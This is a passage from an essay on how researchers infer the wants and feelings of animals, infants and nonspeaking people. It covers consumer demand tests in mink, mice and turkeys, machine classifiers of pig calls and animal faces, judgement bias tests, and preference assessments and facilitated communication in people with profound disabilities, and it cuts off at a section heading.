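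The researchers then blocked one compartment at a time for 24 hours for 14 of the mink (seven males and seven females) and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose by about 34% when the mink could not reach the pool and by 50% when they could not reach food. It did not rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment. Mason and colleagues reported no significant difference between the responses to losing the pool and losing food, but the test statistic in the manuscript (*t* = 2.47 with 14 animals) would normally count as significant, so it may be a misprint. Even if the test did find no significant difference, a result from 14 animals would not show that losing a pool is as bad as going hungry.

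Later results were less consistent. Vinke, Hansen and colleagues reviewed them in *To swim or not to swim* (2008). Two fur trade associations funded the review, although one of the reviewers, Cooper, had worked on the original study. In one later experiment, mink scrabbled to get back to a blocked pool, but their cortisol did not rise significantly. In another, their cortisol rose, peaked in the second week and then fell. Vinke and colleagues suggest that a familiar door that no longer opens might be stressful whatever is behind it. The original experiment counts against this, because the mink's cortisol did not rise when the researchers blocked the nest or the empty compartment.

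Vinke and colleagues' stronger objection is that swimming is probably an incentive that creates its own motivation once a mink has tried it, rather than an innate need. Mink that had never had a pool did not consistently show more pacing or other repetitive movements than mink that had one. Mink also vary, and in one study 14 out of 40 never entered the water. The 2001 experiment is good evidence that taking a pool away frustrates mink that are used to one, but much weaker evidence about mink that have never seen one, which included most of the 30 million farmed mink.

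### Mice that work for a drink

In the mink experiment each animal lived alone, which can affect how hard an animal works. In *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues (2022) kept 12 female mice together in a home cage. A gate let one mouse at a time into a test cage, whenever it liked. In one corner a mouse could always open a drinking spout by poking a sensor once with its nose. In another corner the number of pokes required started at one and rose by one every day, and each time a mouse completed them it got ten seconds of drinking. A mouse's test ended when it had failed to make the required number of pokes for two days in a row.

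| Drink the mice worked for | Drink available for one poke | Highest price any mouse paid | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Bitter quinine | 64 or more | −0.23 |
| Apple juice | Water | 22 | −1.52 |
| Water | Weak acid | 22 | −1.35 |
| Almond milk | Water | 18 | −1.62 |
| Stronger sugar water | Water | 13 | −1.29 |
| Weaker sugar water | Water | 8 | −1.09 |
| Water | Water | 7 | −0.79 |
| Water | Weak salt water | 7 | −1.75 |

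The researchers stopped the quinine test after 64 days, when ten of the 12 mice were still working for water. This shows how much the mice disliked quinine, since the only drink they could get without working contained it.

The mice also made up to seven pokes for water when they could get the same water nearby for one. Animals of many species work for things they could get without working, and laboratory mice have little else to do. Kahnau and colleagues therefore suggest counting only more than seven pokes as evidence that a mouse wants the drink itself. By this standard, the mice did not mind weak salt water and hardly cared about the weaker sugar water.

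The two measures in the table rank the drinks very differently. By elasticity, the mice wanted water they could get next door more than they wanted almond milk, which is hard to believe. Elasticity ignores how much the mice drank when a drink took the fewest pokes, and they drank more milk than water. The maximum price gives a more plausible order, although it puts apple juice slightly above milk, which mice preferred in the earlier choice tests. The gap between 22 pokes and 18 may not mean much, because all the mice had the drinks in the same order over nine months, and only seven were left by the end after deaths and illness unrelated to the experiment.

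### Turkeys and the choice of yardstick

A figure of 22 pokes is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, and researchers often use food. Monckton, van Staaveren and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?*, which tested whether turkeys care about dirty floors. They kept 24 young hens in six pens, each with a home side covered in soiled wood shavings. A push-door led to another side with a different floor or, in one condition, the only feed. The researchers weighted the door with an extra 0%, 20% or 40% of the birds' average body weight.

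All 24 turkeys pushed the heaviest door for feed. Ten pushed it for more soiled shavings, nine for bare rubber mats, five for soiled shavings with a chemical that reduces ammonia, and only four for fresh shavings. The researchers had expected fresh shavings to come first. The number and length of the birds' visits did not differ significantly among the four floors.

These tests don't show that clean litter is a luxury for turkeys, because almost anything would look unimportant next to food under these conditions. The birds had no feed at home during the feed test, but they always had shavings at home during the floor tests, so they were comparing a meal with no meal and one floor with another. Breeders have also selected turkeys for fast growth, which may have given them an abnormally strong drive to eat.

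The weighted doors may also have failed to measure how strongly the turkeys wanted to get through. Adding weight made no significant difference to how often they went through or how long they stayed. The doors were designed for laying hens, and Monckton and colleagues suggest that turkeys, with their large breast muscles, may have found them awkward at any weight. By the last week, 54% of the birds had signs of footpad dermatitis, a painful condition that wet litter can cause, and this may have put them off walking anywhere except to eat. The researchers advise farmers to manage litter carefully because turkeys don't seem to avoid floors that could harm them.

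### What else changes the price

If an animal budgets its energy as economists assume a shopper budgets money, it should work less hard for luxuries when it is hungry. Asher, Kirkden and Bateson (2009), in *An empirical investigation of two assumptions of motivation testing in captive starlings*, tested this on 16 wild-caught starlings, which pushed a door held shut by a magnet to reach either a tray of turf or some leafy cover. When their food was rationed, the birds lost about six grams each but, contrary to the prediction, were willing to push harder for both resources. They may have been searching for food, because in training they had received mealworms for going through the door. A researcher who tested them only when they were hungry would have overestimated how much they usually wanted cover.

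The starlings' demand also depended on how much harder the door had become to open since the day before. Experimenters usually increase the effort required in steps, so the size of those steps can affect the result.

Time can also act as a budget, and some experimenters shorten the time an animal has to use its resources. Asher and colleagues point out that this method is biased against activities that take a long time. A tired animal with only a few minutes available may not bother to sleep, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that sleep is a luxury.

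The length of a test session also affects measured demand. In *The effects of session length on demand functions generated using FR schedules*, hens worked in sessions of 10, 40, 60 or 120 minutes. In the shortest sessions, their demand was more elastic when each reward took few responses. Demand can also depend on whether the animal can get the resource outside the test. In a *closed economy*, such as the mink's cages, it cannot. In an *open economy*, the animal goes back to a home cage and may get the resource there, so it can wait. *Within-session changes in rats' food-demand elasticity* reports that demand is commonly more elastic in open economies, but notes that open-economy sessions are usually much shorter, which might explain some of the difference.

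An animal will also work less for something if it has a good substitute. Vinke and colleagues describe experiments in which mink pressed a lever for a pool or a running wheel. When one was free, the mink did not use it more as the other required more presses, so a wheel did not replace a pool. Their demand for the two fell by the same proportion as the required presses increased, but this does not mean that a farmer could provide either one.

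Being able to see a resource can affect how hard an animal works for it. Warburton and Mason (2003), in *Is out of sight out of mind?*, tested six mink with the resources nearby and then with them distant and screened from view. Food ranked first in both conditions, but the mink worked less for toys they could not see. Of five measures of demand, only the maximum price was unaffected.

This is one reason to prefer the maximum price to elasticity. Another is that animals can make up for fewer visits by doing more on each one. As doors became heavier, mink went to the pool less often but swam more each time, so a count of visits exaggerated how much swimming they gave up. *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals* recommends the maximum price partly because such changes do not distort it. *The use of demand functions to assess behavioural priorities in farm animals* (Jensen, Pedersen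 and Ladewig, 2004) argues that elasticity can still rank what matters to farm animals, provided that researchers check the effects of short rewards, isolation and earlier deprivation.

### Wanting and liking

In *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough reason that feelings motivate behaviour in humans, so if other animals are similar, measuring what they prefer will reveal what gives them pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that preferences do not always reveal pleasure. Being driven to get something (*wanting*) and enjoying it once it is there (*liking*) usually go together, but they depend on partly different processes in the brain.

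Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the parts of rats' brains that drive them to seek rewards. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar solution in the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats do, so they apparently still liked food they no longer wanted.

An experiment by Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats want food more without making them enjoy it more. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, made the rats eat eagerly. If the stimulation had made food more enjoyable, they should also have licked their lips more at the taste of sugar, but they did not. These facial reactions are only indirect evidence of pleasure, but they don't depend on how hard the rat works.

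A demand test measures how hard an animal works before it gets a reward, when wanting controls its behavior. Deprivation, a reminder of the reward or an addictive drug can increase wanting more than enjoyment, and the test will then overestimate the animal's pleasure. The test can also underestimate pleasure, as it would for Berridge and Robinson's rats, which would not have worked for sugar they still seemed to like.

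The same problem affects the argument about mink. Vinke and colleagues compare the pool to a rodent's running wheel and write that once animals have experienced it, "they like it". Their evidence is that mink work for the pool and become frustrated without it, which is evidence of wanting. Frustration is bad for a mink even if swimming gives it little pleasure, so the finding still matters for welfare. But a farmer could prevent that frustration either by providing a pool or by never letting the mink experience one, and the demand curve does not show which would give the mink a better life.

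### Using a demand curve to make decisions

An automated system could run tests like the one on mice for months without anyone handling the animals. If most of a group kept working for a familiar resource as the effort required increased, and had no good substitute for it, the system could reasonably infer that they wanted it strongly and that removing it would frustrate them. This would justify giving that resource priority over one that the same animals stopped working for when the effort required was still low.

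An animal's lack of effort to reach a resource would not justify taking it away. The turkeys did little to reach cleaner litter, even though dirty litter can injure their feet. In *The science of animal suffering*, Dawkins treats health as a separate question from what animals want, and proposes defining positive and negative emotional states by what animals will work to get or avoid. Dawkins accepts that conscious feelings may or may not accompany these states, so a system that used this definition could measure an animal's emotional state without knowing whether the animal felt anything.

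Comparing the weights that different animals will push is also risky. A door of 1.25 kilograms weighs more than a typical female mink but only about 70% as much as a typical male, so a male that opens it may want the pool less than a female that gives up. Dividing the door's weight by the animal's would help adjust for strength, but it would not show whether pushing a given weight feels equally unpleasant to both. The measurements also don't show when going without something becomes suffering, so people still have to decide how hard an animal must work for something before a farmer has to provide it.

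## Can feelings be read from calls, faces and bodies?

Demand tests measure what an animal will work for, which may differ from what it enjoys, and they can take months. Microphones and cameras give results much sooner and can pick up reactions to things no animal would choose, such as a broken leg. Many researchers therefore hope a program could infer how an animal feels from a squeal or a narrowed eye.

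Most of this research describes a feeling by its *valence* (how good or bad it feels) and its *arousal* (how activated the body is). A frightened dog and a dog greeting its owner may be equally aroused, but one feels bad and the other good. Valence matters more for welfare, but Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer (2025) point out in *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations* that it is notoriously difficult to infer, while arousal is fairly easy to infer from heart rate, stress hormones or movement.

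### How researchers build a classifier of feeling

A *classifier* is a program that sorts inputs into categories. In *Classification of pig calls produced from birth to slaughter*, Briefer, Sypherd and colleagues (2022) built one using methods typical of the field. Five research groups pooled their recordings of pigs, and the team selected 7,414 clear calls from 411 animals in 19 kinds of situation. They labelled each call positive or negative, then converted it into a *spectrogram*, an image showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time.

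Next they split the calls at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. During training, a neural network predicted the label of each picture, and an algorithm adjusted the network to reduce its errors. On the test calls, the network gave the right valence label 91.5% of the time. A second network, trained to identify the situation, was right 81.5% of the time.

The valence figure is less impressive than it looks. About 69% of the calls had a negative label, so a program that labelled every call negative would have scored 69%. The team also divided the calls into training and test sets without keeping each pig's calls together, so the network may have done well partly by recognising individual voices. They kept whichever version of the network did best on the test calls, which tends to inflate a score. They also tried a simpler method based on four acoustic measurements, which correctly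 labelled 85.2% of the calls used to develop it but only 61.7% of other calls, with chance at 50.5%.

### Where the labels come from

Briefer and colleagues chose the labels by what they call "intuitive inference". They assumed that pigs feel bad in situations that pigs avoid and that would harm survival or breeding in the wild, such as isolation, fights and restraint, and that pigs feel good when nursing, huddling or rejoining companions. All calls from the same situation got the same label, so if a sibling pushed a piglet off a teat during nursing and the piglet squealed, the squeal would count as positive.

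A network can therefore score well by recognising the situation without detecting feelings. If the labels matched the pigs' real feelings 80% of the time, a perfect reader of those feelings would score only 80%, below the network that scored 91.5%. More recordings labelled the same way would not reveal this problem.

Some researchers rely on experts instead. In *Emotional valence*, 28 specialists in pig behaviour ranked 11 situations by how negative they were for piglets. Calls were longer in the situations they ranked as worse, but none of the other acoustic measures tracked the ranking. The experts were also judging situations, not individual calls. In *Framework for Classification of Fattening Pig Vocalizations in a Conventional Farm*, Nicolaisen, Bollmann and colleagues (2025) used expert knowledge to sort sounds and the accompanying behaviour into "positive/neutral", "negative" and "others".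 Because the first category combines positive and neutral states, a program trained on these categories could not distinguish a pig that is enjoying itself from one that feels neutral.

Lefèvre and colleagues had better labels for their 3,181 calls from seven hoofed species, including pigs, goats and horses. Earlier studies had checked the situations against the animals' posture and movement and, in the domestic species, physiological measures. The researchers left out situations of very high arousal and put all of each animal's calls in either the training set or the test set. Their program was right about 89.5% of the test calls, but always answering "negative" would have scored 81%. A fairer measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the program's success rates on positive calls (75.0%) and negative calls (92.8%). It was 83.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

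That is well above chance but probably optimistic, because the researchers picked the split between training and test calls that gave the best performance. The physiological checks are also of limited help with valence, since heart rate and stress hormones mostly reflect arousal.

### What people hear in a pig's call

*Can people hear how a pig feels?* (Zaugg, 2026) describes an experiment by Winters, Sleurs and Gorssen that tested what pig calls convey to listeners who don't know the situation. They took more than 2,000 clips from an online database. Listeners saw no video and did not know where or when the calls were recorded.

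In the first part, 224 people each sorted 40 clips into groups and named the groups themselves. People who knew pigs and people who did not produced almost the same groups, and these closely matched the structure that a neural network had found in the spectrograms. Pig calls therefore contain patterns that both people and machines can detect. But only about one in five of the group names referred to a feeling.

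In the second part, 159 people each heard 25 clips. For each clip, they chose one of 18 situations or "no idea", then rated the call from very negative to very positive. They named the right situation 8.0% of the time, compared with the 5.6% expected by chance.

Listeners' ratings matched the positive or negative label 60.1% of the time, excluding neutral ratings, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agreement disappeared when the researchers removed extreme situations such as castration, restraint and fighting. Listeners grouped calls from a bare concrete pen with those from a pen with straw, and on average rated the calls from the concrete pen slightly more positively.

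Ordinary grunts may carry little information about valence. The labels may also be wrong, since a pig with straw is not content every minute, and a pig on concrete may grunt for the same reasons as any other pig. The listeners' answers fit both explanations, and a machine might still detect something people miss. But if a program learned to call the straw-pen grunts positive, its accuracy would not be evidence that the pigs in that pen felt better.

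People have done better with some other species. Maier, Ishiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Humans correctly assign emotional valence of rat vocalizations*, shifted rats' ultrasonic calls into the range of human hearing. Listeners judged the calls' valence correctly, although their accuracy depended on the size of the shift. *Dogs' reactions to motivations and emotions in conspecific and heterospecific vocalizations* lists studies in which people recognised valence in the calls of dogs, apes and horses, and studies in which they failed with unfamiliar or distantly related species. The pig experiment suggests that results differ partly because some tests are easier than others. A test that includes castration is much easier than one that compares two kinds of pen.

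### Detecting acute pain

Winters, Sleurs and Gorssen conclude that listening is most promising for emergencies, such as a piglet trapped under a sow. Nääs, Pereira and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Hierarchical Acoustic Encoding Distress in Pigs*. They recorded 40 pigs at four stages of growth, under normal conditions and after causing hunger, thirst, cold, heat or pain, and tested their classifier only on pigs whose recordings had not been used to train it. Its balanced accuracy across the six conditions was 61%, compared with 17% for guessing. It correctly classified 83% of the pain recordings but only 46% of the normal ones, which it often misclassified as thirst.

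"Pain" here meant a firm squeeze around the middle, like the restraint a handler uses for a vaccination, so the pigs may have been frightened as much as hurt. When squeezed, piglets in their first four weeks were about 12 decibels louder than normal, but pigs close to slaughter weight were only 5 decibels louder. A program tuned to piglets could therefore miss pain in older pigs.

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms when pain is rare. The results of Nääs and colleagues imply that their classifier reported pain in roughly 4.5% of recordings from pigs in the other conditions. Suppose that rate held in a barn where one recording in 1,000 came from a pig in pain. Because the classifier also misses some pain, it would raise about 55 false alarms for each correct one, and a farmer would soon stop checking. The system would have to combine sound with other evidence, such as temperature,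 water flow or video.

### Scoring pain from faces

Vets and laboratory staff often judge pain with a *grimace scale*, a list of facial changes that tend to appear when a species is in pain. The Feline Grimace Scale, for example, rates a cat's ears, eyes, muzzle, whiskers and head position from zero to two each. To automate the judgement of pain, researchers mark fixed points such as the tips of the ears on photographs of the face, and train a classifier on the distances between them.

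*Automated landmark-based cat facial analysis and its applications* reports 73% accuracy in recognising pain in cats when people placed 48 facial points by hand, and 66% when a program placed them. Placing them by hand takes a trained person more than five and a half minutes per photograph, so a clinic would probably have to use the less accurate automatic version. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Neurology*, gives accuracies of about 77% for methods based on facial points and about 65% for networks that work directly on the image. One classifier for horses reached 88.3%, but *Automated recognition of emotional states of horses from facial expressions* notes that its developers did not test it on horses it had not been trained on.

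These programs also depend on labels that people supply. *From facial expressions to algorithms* describes two ways of labelling an animal as in pain. Some researchers rely on its behaviour, usually as judged by an expert. Others apply the label because they recorded the animal during a painful procedure. The second method lets them film the same animal with and without the procedure, which helps account for differences between individuals. But a cat photographed after surgery may also be drowsy from the anaesthetic, and a program could learn to recognise drowsiness instead of pain. A program trained on experts' scores learns to reproduce their judgements, including the mistakes they make when they are tired or when an animal hides its pain.

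Programs can also fail on animals that look different from those in the training photographs. According to *An accurately supervised motion-aware deep network for non-contact pain assessment*, two earlier systems worked only on white mice, although most mice in pain research are black. In *Explainable automated pain recognition in cats*, the classifier relied most on the mouth, while people using the grimace scale had found the ears more reliable. The researchers suspect that the ears were harder for the program to use because their shape varied between breeds, but camera angle or lighting could also explain the result.

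Nurses use similar scales for people who cannot describe their pain. The Premature Infant Pain Profile scores a newborn's bulging brow, squeezed eyes and the fold beside the nose, along with heart rate and blood oxygen. It also adjusts for how premature and alert the baby is, because very premature babies often react less to the same needle prick. PAINAD, a scale for people with advanced dementia, gives zero to two points each for breathing, vocal sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily a carer can console the person.

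Software trained on these scores would repeat the scales' mistakes. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, so a patient in severe pain may hardly grimace, while a confused patient may cry out from fear and score as if in pain. A system trained mostly on light-skinned faces could also do badly on dark-skinned ones, much as the mouse systems did with black fur. An overall accuracy figure would hide such failures, so developers need to report results separately by skin tone, age and illness. Many people in the earlier stages of dementia can still say whether they hurt, which gives developers a way to check the software that they don't have with animals or newborns.

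### Testing for optimism

Judgement bias tests, which gave unclear results with hens, infer mood from an animal's choices instead of labelling its face or sounds. They rest on the finding that people tend to expect worse outcomes when they are in a low mood. In the usual procedure, described in *Cognitive bias in animal behavior science*, an animal learns to go left after a low tone for a large reward and right after a high tone for a small one. Once it chooses correctly about 80% of the time, the experimenter plays a tone between the two. Going left suggests that the animal expects the large reward.

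Gazzano, Ciurli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks*, reviewed 32 studies of dogs, 28 of which used places instead of tones. A dog learns that a bowl in one place contains food and a bowl in another does not. The experimenter then puts the bowl somewhere between the two and times the dog's approach. Many researchers adjust for the dog's usual speed:

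$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{t - t_{\text{food}}}{t_{\text{empty}} - t_{\text{food}}}$$

Here *t* is the dog's time to reach the bowl in the new place, and the other two terms are its average times to reach the place with food and the place without. A dog that averages 2 seconds to the food and 10 to the empty bowl, and takes 4 to reach the new bowl between them, scores 25. A score near 0 means the dog treated the new bowl as if it held food.

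Some treatments, including the hormone oxytocin and scent-finding games, shifted dogs' responses. But dogs often gave different results when researchers tested them again, and many ran to the uncertain bowl so fast that the test could hardly detect an increase in optimism. In a study of 16 Labradors, performance on a separate spatial learning test accounted for 56% of the variation in approach times, so a dog might approach slowly because it learns poorly rather than because it is pessimistic. Gazzano and colleagues conclude that the bowl test is not ready to measure dogs' welfare outside research.

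Results from other species are also mixed. In *Happy hamsters?*, a richer cage made hamsters more optimistic about mildly ambiguous cues but not about truly ambiguous ones. *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias* combined 557 results from 20 articles on drugs that alter mood. The size of the effect varied greatly with the drug, the dose, the cue and the institution that ran the experiment. The test still gives useful evidence when researchers compare groups, because the results can contradict their assumptions about which housing is better, but it gives much weaker evidence about any one animal.

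### Validating a sign of a hidden feeling

Nobody can observe another animal's feelings directly, so a measure of feeling can't be checked against a known value, as a new thermometer can be checked against one that works. *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare* (Browning, 2023) proposes a way around this problem that distinguishes two kinds of welfare indicator. *Causal indicators*, such as an injury, change the feeling, while *effect indicators*, such as a squeal, are changed by it.

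Browning's method has four steps. A researcher first makes a plausible assumption about one kind of indicator, for example that castration hurts piglets, because they have pain nerves and injuries threatened their ancestors. The researcher then varies that indicator and checks whether one of the other kind changes with it. This could mean comparing the squeals of piglets during castration with those of piglets that are only held.

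So far the result is only as reliable as the assumption. The third step is therefore to repeat the test with different assumptions, such as that a local anaesthetic reduces pain, and see whether the squeals change as expected. If they consistently do, the researcher can move to the fourth step and use squeals to test other indicators.

Repetition helps because separate tests are unlikely to go wrong in the same direction. Suppose each of three tests has a 20% chance of wrongly supporting a worthless indicator. If their errors are independent, all three will do so only 0.8% of the time. By contrast, if a conclusion depends on every inference in a chain of five, and each is 90% reliable, all five will be correct only 59% of the time.

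Mason (2026), in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, sets out five tests for indicators of bad feelings, each with its own assumption.

| Test | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the signs that people show when they report the feeling | Drooling and groaning as signs of nausea in dogs | The two species share the relevant biology |
| Expose animals to something they avoid | Zebrafish keep still and stay near the walls more in tanks they dislike | Avoidance reflects a bad feeling |
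| Expose animals to something that would threaten survival or breeding in the wild | Mice that lose their mother early chew at the bars more | Animals evolved to feel bad about such threats |
| Give a drug that alters mood | Anti-anxiety drugs make rodents spend less time in the enclosed parts of a maze | The drug changes feelings in the expected way |
| Compare with an indicator that has already passed | Grimace scores rise with tooth-grinding and hunched postures | The older indicator is valid |

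Rats' ultrasonic calls do well by this standard. Jirkof and colleagues report that rats make more calls at around 50 kilohertz during play and fewer in unpleasant conditions. They also report that rats find recordings of these calls rewarding, and that the calls involve the same brain systems and drugs as human pleasure. Calls at 22 kilohertz follow events such as electric shocks. Mouse calls have no comparable pattern, so the success with rats does not carry over to mice.

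The pig classifiers have had much less of this kind of testing. Their accuracy figures mostly measure agreement with a single set of assumptions about situations. Several tests can share an error if they all use violent or frightening events, because a sign that tracks only arousal would pass every one. Researchers can guard against this by adding exciting events that animals seek out, such as play, and dull conditions that they try to leave. But no number of tests would show that an animal feels anything, since every test is designed on the assumption that there is a feeling to detect.

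### Decoding what animals say

Some researchers are trying to find out what animals' calls mean. Pilcher (2026), in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals*, reports that elephants, marmosets and bottlenose dolphins use something like names. A team in Florida has recorded more than 250 *signature whistles*, each belonging to one dolphin. About half of the whistles from free-swimming dolphins were not signature whistles, and the team identified 20 new types that several dolphins shared. To find out what these shared whistles do, the team played them underwater and filmed the dolphins' reactions from drones.

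Euronews' *Could artificial intelligence help us talk with animals one day?* (2026) calls translation a distant prospect, which fits the evidence better than Pilcher's claim that people are on the cusp of conversing with animals. Programs are good at finding patterns in more recordings than anyone could listen to, but finding a pattern doesn't establish what the calls mean. For example, the network of Briefer and colleagues split the calls of reunited pigs into separate clusters that the researchers had not specified. Two teams had made those recordings with slightly different procedures, so the clusters might reflect different kinds of call or only the difference in procedures.

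Dogs that press buttons to play recorded words raise a similar question. Pilcher describes research in which many dogs looked towards the door at the word "outside", whoever pressed the button. Critics reply that this shows the dogs can respond to the word, but doesn't show what the word means to them.

Even a perfect dictionary of animal calls would leave out much of what a carer needs to know. If a dolphin whistles another's name, a listener who recognises the name still can't tell whether the caller is lonely, frightened or about to share a fish. If a call means "hawk", a listener learns that a hawk is overhead, but not how much the caller is suffering. A call that meant "I want that" would express a preference, but the preference could be a bad guide to the animal's interests. For example, a dog could learn to press a button for chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs.

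## How are the preferences of infants and people with severe impairments tested?

Newborn babies cannot walk through a maze or push a weighted door, so researchers watch where they look. In the late 1950s the psychologist Robert Fantz began laying babies under pairs of pictures and watching through a peephole to see which picture they looked at. If babies look longer at one picture wherever it hangs, they must be able to tell the two apart. Psychologists call this method *preferential looking*, although they mostly use it to find out what babies can distinguish, and seldom what they like.

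Fantz also found that babies look less and less at a picture they keep seeing, and turn to a new one. *Novelty, attention, and challenges for developmental psychology* notes that this decline, known as *habituation*, also occurs in many animals and even in newborn babies. In *Visual habituation in deaf and hearing infants*, each trial ends when the baby has looked away from the picture for more than a second or when 20 seconds have passed. Once the baby's looks have become short enough, the experimenter shows something new and times how long the baby looks at it.

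In *The Novelty Effect as a Predictor of Language Outcome*, 32 infants looked at a face for only 5.5 seconds on average by the end of habituation. In the test trials, which introduced a new face, they looked for 12.7 seconds on average and gave the new face two-thirds of their attention. They had clearly recognised the old face. But a long look is not a reliable sign of wanting, because it would imply that babies prefer strangers to the parents they see all day.

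Babies do not always look longer at what is new, either. In *Very young infants learn abstract rules in the visual modality*, babies saw sequences of dog pictures that followed a rule, such as two of the same dog and then a different one. They then saw new dogs in sequences that either kept or broke the rule. The researchers did not predict which kind the babies would look at longer, partly because earlier experiments on rule learning had found both results. A difference in either direction would show that the babies had learned the rule, but it would reveal very little about what they wanted, since a baby may stare at something because it is pleasant, new, confusing or alarming.

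A baby can control some of what it hears by sucking on a dummy with a pressure sensor inside. A sound plays when the baby sucks hard enough or in a particular rhythm. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer set one rhythm to play a recording of the baby's mother and another to play a recording of a different woman. The newborns shifted towards the rhythm that played their mother. This is much closer to the choice tests used with mice and hens, because the baby's behaviour determines what it hears. However, it only reveals a preference between two sounds over the next few seconds.

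### Offering choices to people with profound disabilities

Some people with profound intellectual disabilities never learn to speak or sign, and the staff who looked after them used to guess what they liked. In 1985 Pace and colleagues tried a more systematic method, putting one item at a time, such as a fan or a drink, in front of a person and recording whether the person reached or moved towards it within a few seconds. They counted an item as preferred if the person approached it at least 80% of the time.

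However, some people reach for nearly everything, so their results don't distinguish a favourite from something they merely tolerate. In 1992, Fisher and colleagues therefore offered two items at once and let the person have only one. This takes longer, because sixteen items make 120 pairs, but *Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism* reports that it better predicts which items will motivate someone.

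Researchers check the prediction by giving the person the chosen item each time they do something simple, such as pressing a switch. If the person starts pressing more often, the item is a *reinforcer*, meaning that it makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. This is a version of a consumer demand test that usually requires little effort from the person. In 1991 Green et al. found that highly preferred items were likely to work as reinforcers, that other items did not work, and that people's preferences tended to last.

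Testing whether a person will work for an item fails for some of the people who need the test most. In a 1996 experiment by Ivancic and Bailey, three people who reliably approached an item still would not work for it, and none of the people whom staff had long struggled to teach worked for anything. That group moved less and responded more slowly, so perhaps the task was too hard for them, or perhaps nothing on offer appealed to them. Spevak et al. (2008) point out that few studies have concentrated on people who can barely move, and list other signs that researchers have used, including smiling, laughing and looking at an item. Looking is as ambiguous here as it is with infants, because someone who stares at a vibrating cushion may only be curious about what it is.

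### How well do carers know?

Researchers run tests of 120 trials because carers cannot reliably name a person's favourites. Green and colleagues compared carers' opinions with test results in 1988 and 1991, and the two did not match in either study. Parsons and Reid reported in 1990, in *Assessing Food Preferences Among Persons with Profound Mental Retardation*, that carers' opinions did not predict which food and drink people chose. The tests did predict what the same people chose at ordinary mealtimes, and carers could run them with some supervision.

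Carers' predictions were more accurate in *Validating predicted activity preferences of individuals with severe disabilities* (Newton et al., 1993). Staff correctly predicted about three-quarters of the choices that adults with severe disabilities made between activities, but did well only when the person liked one much more than the other. But *A systematic evaluation of preferences identified through person-centered planning* (Reid et al., 1999) found that even plans drawn up around a person's wishes could get those wishes wrong.

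People with dementia can sometimes both say what they like and take the test, so researchers can compare what they say, what their carers say and what they choose in the test. *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia* (2026) reports this comparison for four people. Carers named six of the seven activities that the participants named themselves, and for three of the four people at least one of the named activities also ranked highly in the test. But one woman, Dorothy, chose a puzzle above everything else, although neither she nor her carers had mentioned puzzles. Four people are too few to give a reliable rate of agreement, but the result suggests that carers judge preferences better when the person used to be able to tell them things.

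Carers' opinions are probably most useful for deciding which options to offer. In 2026, *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment* tested which kinds of social contact people preferred. The researchers interviewed two carers about each participant and observed the participant directly, then offered the resulting options in pairs for the participant to choose between. A carer may say that someone loves having her hands clapped together, which no standard set of items would include. The test can show whether the carer is right.

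### Facilitated communication

A choice between juice and music reveals very little of what a family would like to know. *Facilitated communication*, which reached the United States in the late 1980s, seemed to provide the rest. A helper, called a facilitator, supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person points at letters or types. *Perspective*, an article defending the method, explains that the facilitator steadies the person's movements, holds back impulsive ones and gives encouragement, with the aim of withdrawing physical support over time. Many people who had never shown any sign that they could read began to produce whole sentences.

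In 1991, staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, began using the method with autistic residents. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues then ran an experiment there, published in 1993, expecting it to provide some evidence that the messages were genuine. They picked the centre's 12 most competent typists and nine of the staff who helped them. According to *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a detailed account by an opponent of the method, nine of the 12 regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations. All 12 agreed to take part by typing with a helper, though the researchers also got permission from a parent, guardian or committee.

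The participants had to name pictures of familiar objects. In some trials only the participant saw a picture, and he or she typed the answer with or without a helper's physical support. In others the helper also saw a picture, either the same one or a different one, and a screen kept each from seeing the other's. Judges who did not know the method scored the answers. In 180 trials they found no clear case of a participant naming a picture that only he or she had seen. According to the study's summary in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*, when the two pictures differed, the only ones named correctly were those the helper saw.

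The trials in which the participant and the helper saw different pictures matter most. If the participants had failed because they were nervous or could not find the right word, they would have typed nothing, or something wrong. Instead, the typed answers correctly named pictures that only the helpers holding their hands had seen. The helpers had been choosing the letters without realising it, presumably including when the participants appeared to consent to the experiment. People at a Ouija board similarly push the pointer while believing that they are following it.

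A second experiment from 1993, by Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues, tested 21 people before they tried the method, when they first used it, and after 20 hours of training. During the training, some helpers reported new abilities in the people they were helping. But when the helpers could not see or hear the questions, none of the 21 showed any unexpected ability to read or communicate, according to SUNY Cortland.

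By then people were acting on the messages. Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* describes a nonspeaking girl who appeared to accuse her father and brother of sexual abuse in typed messages. Howard Shane, a specialist in communication aids, showed the girl and her helper separate pictures, and every correct answer named what the helper had seen. Mistakes about everyday life can also do harm. Wheeler and colleagues expected people to use typed requests to decide where a resident lived and which drugs he took. A helper's unconscious guess would then replace what the resident had been showing through his own behaviour.

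*Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a systematic review for the main international society for communication aids, concluded that the helpers were writing the messages in facilitated communication. This answer is clearer than the answers to most questions about non-verbal people.

### The dispute over letterboards

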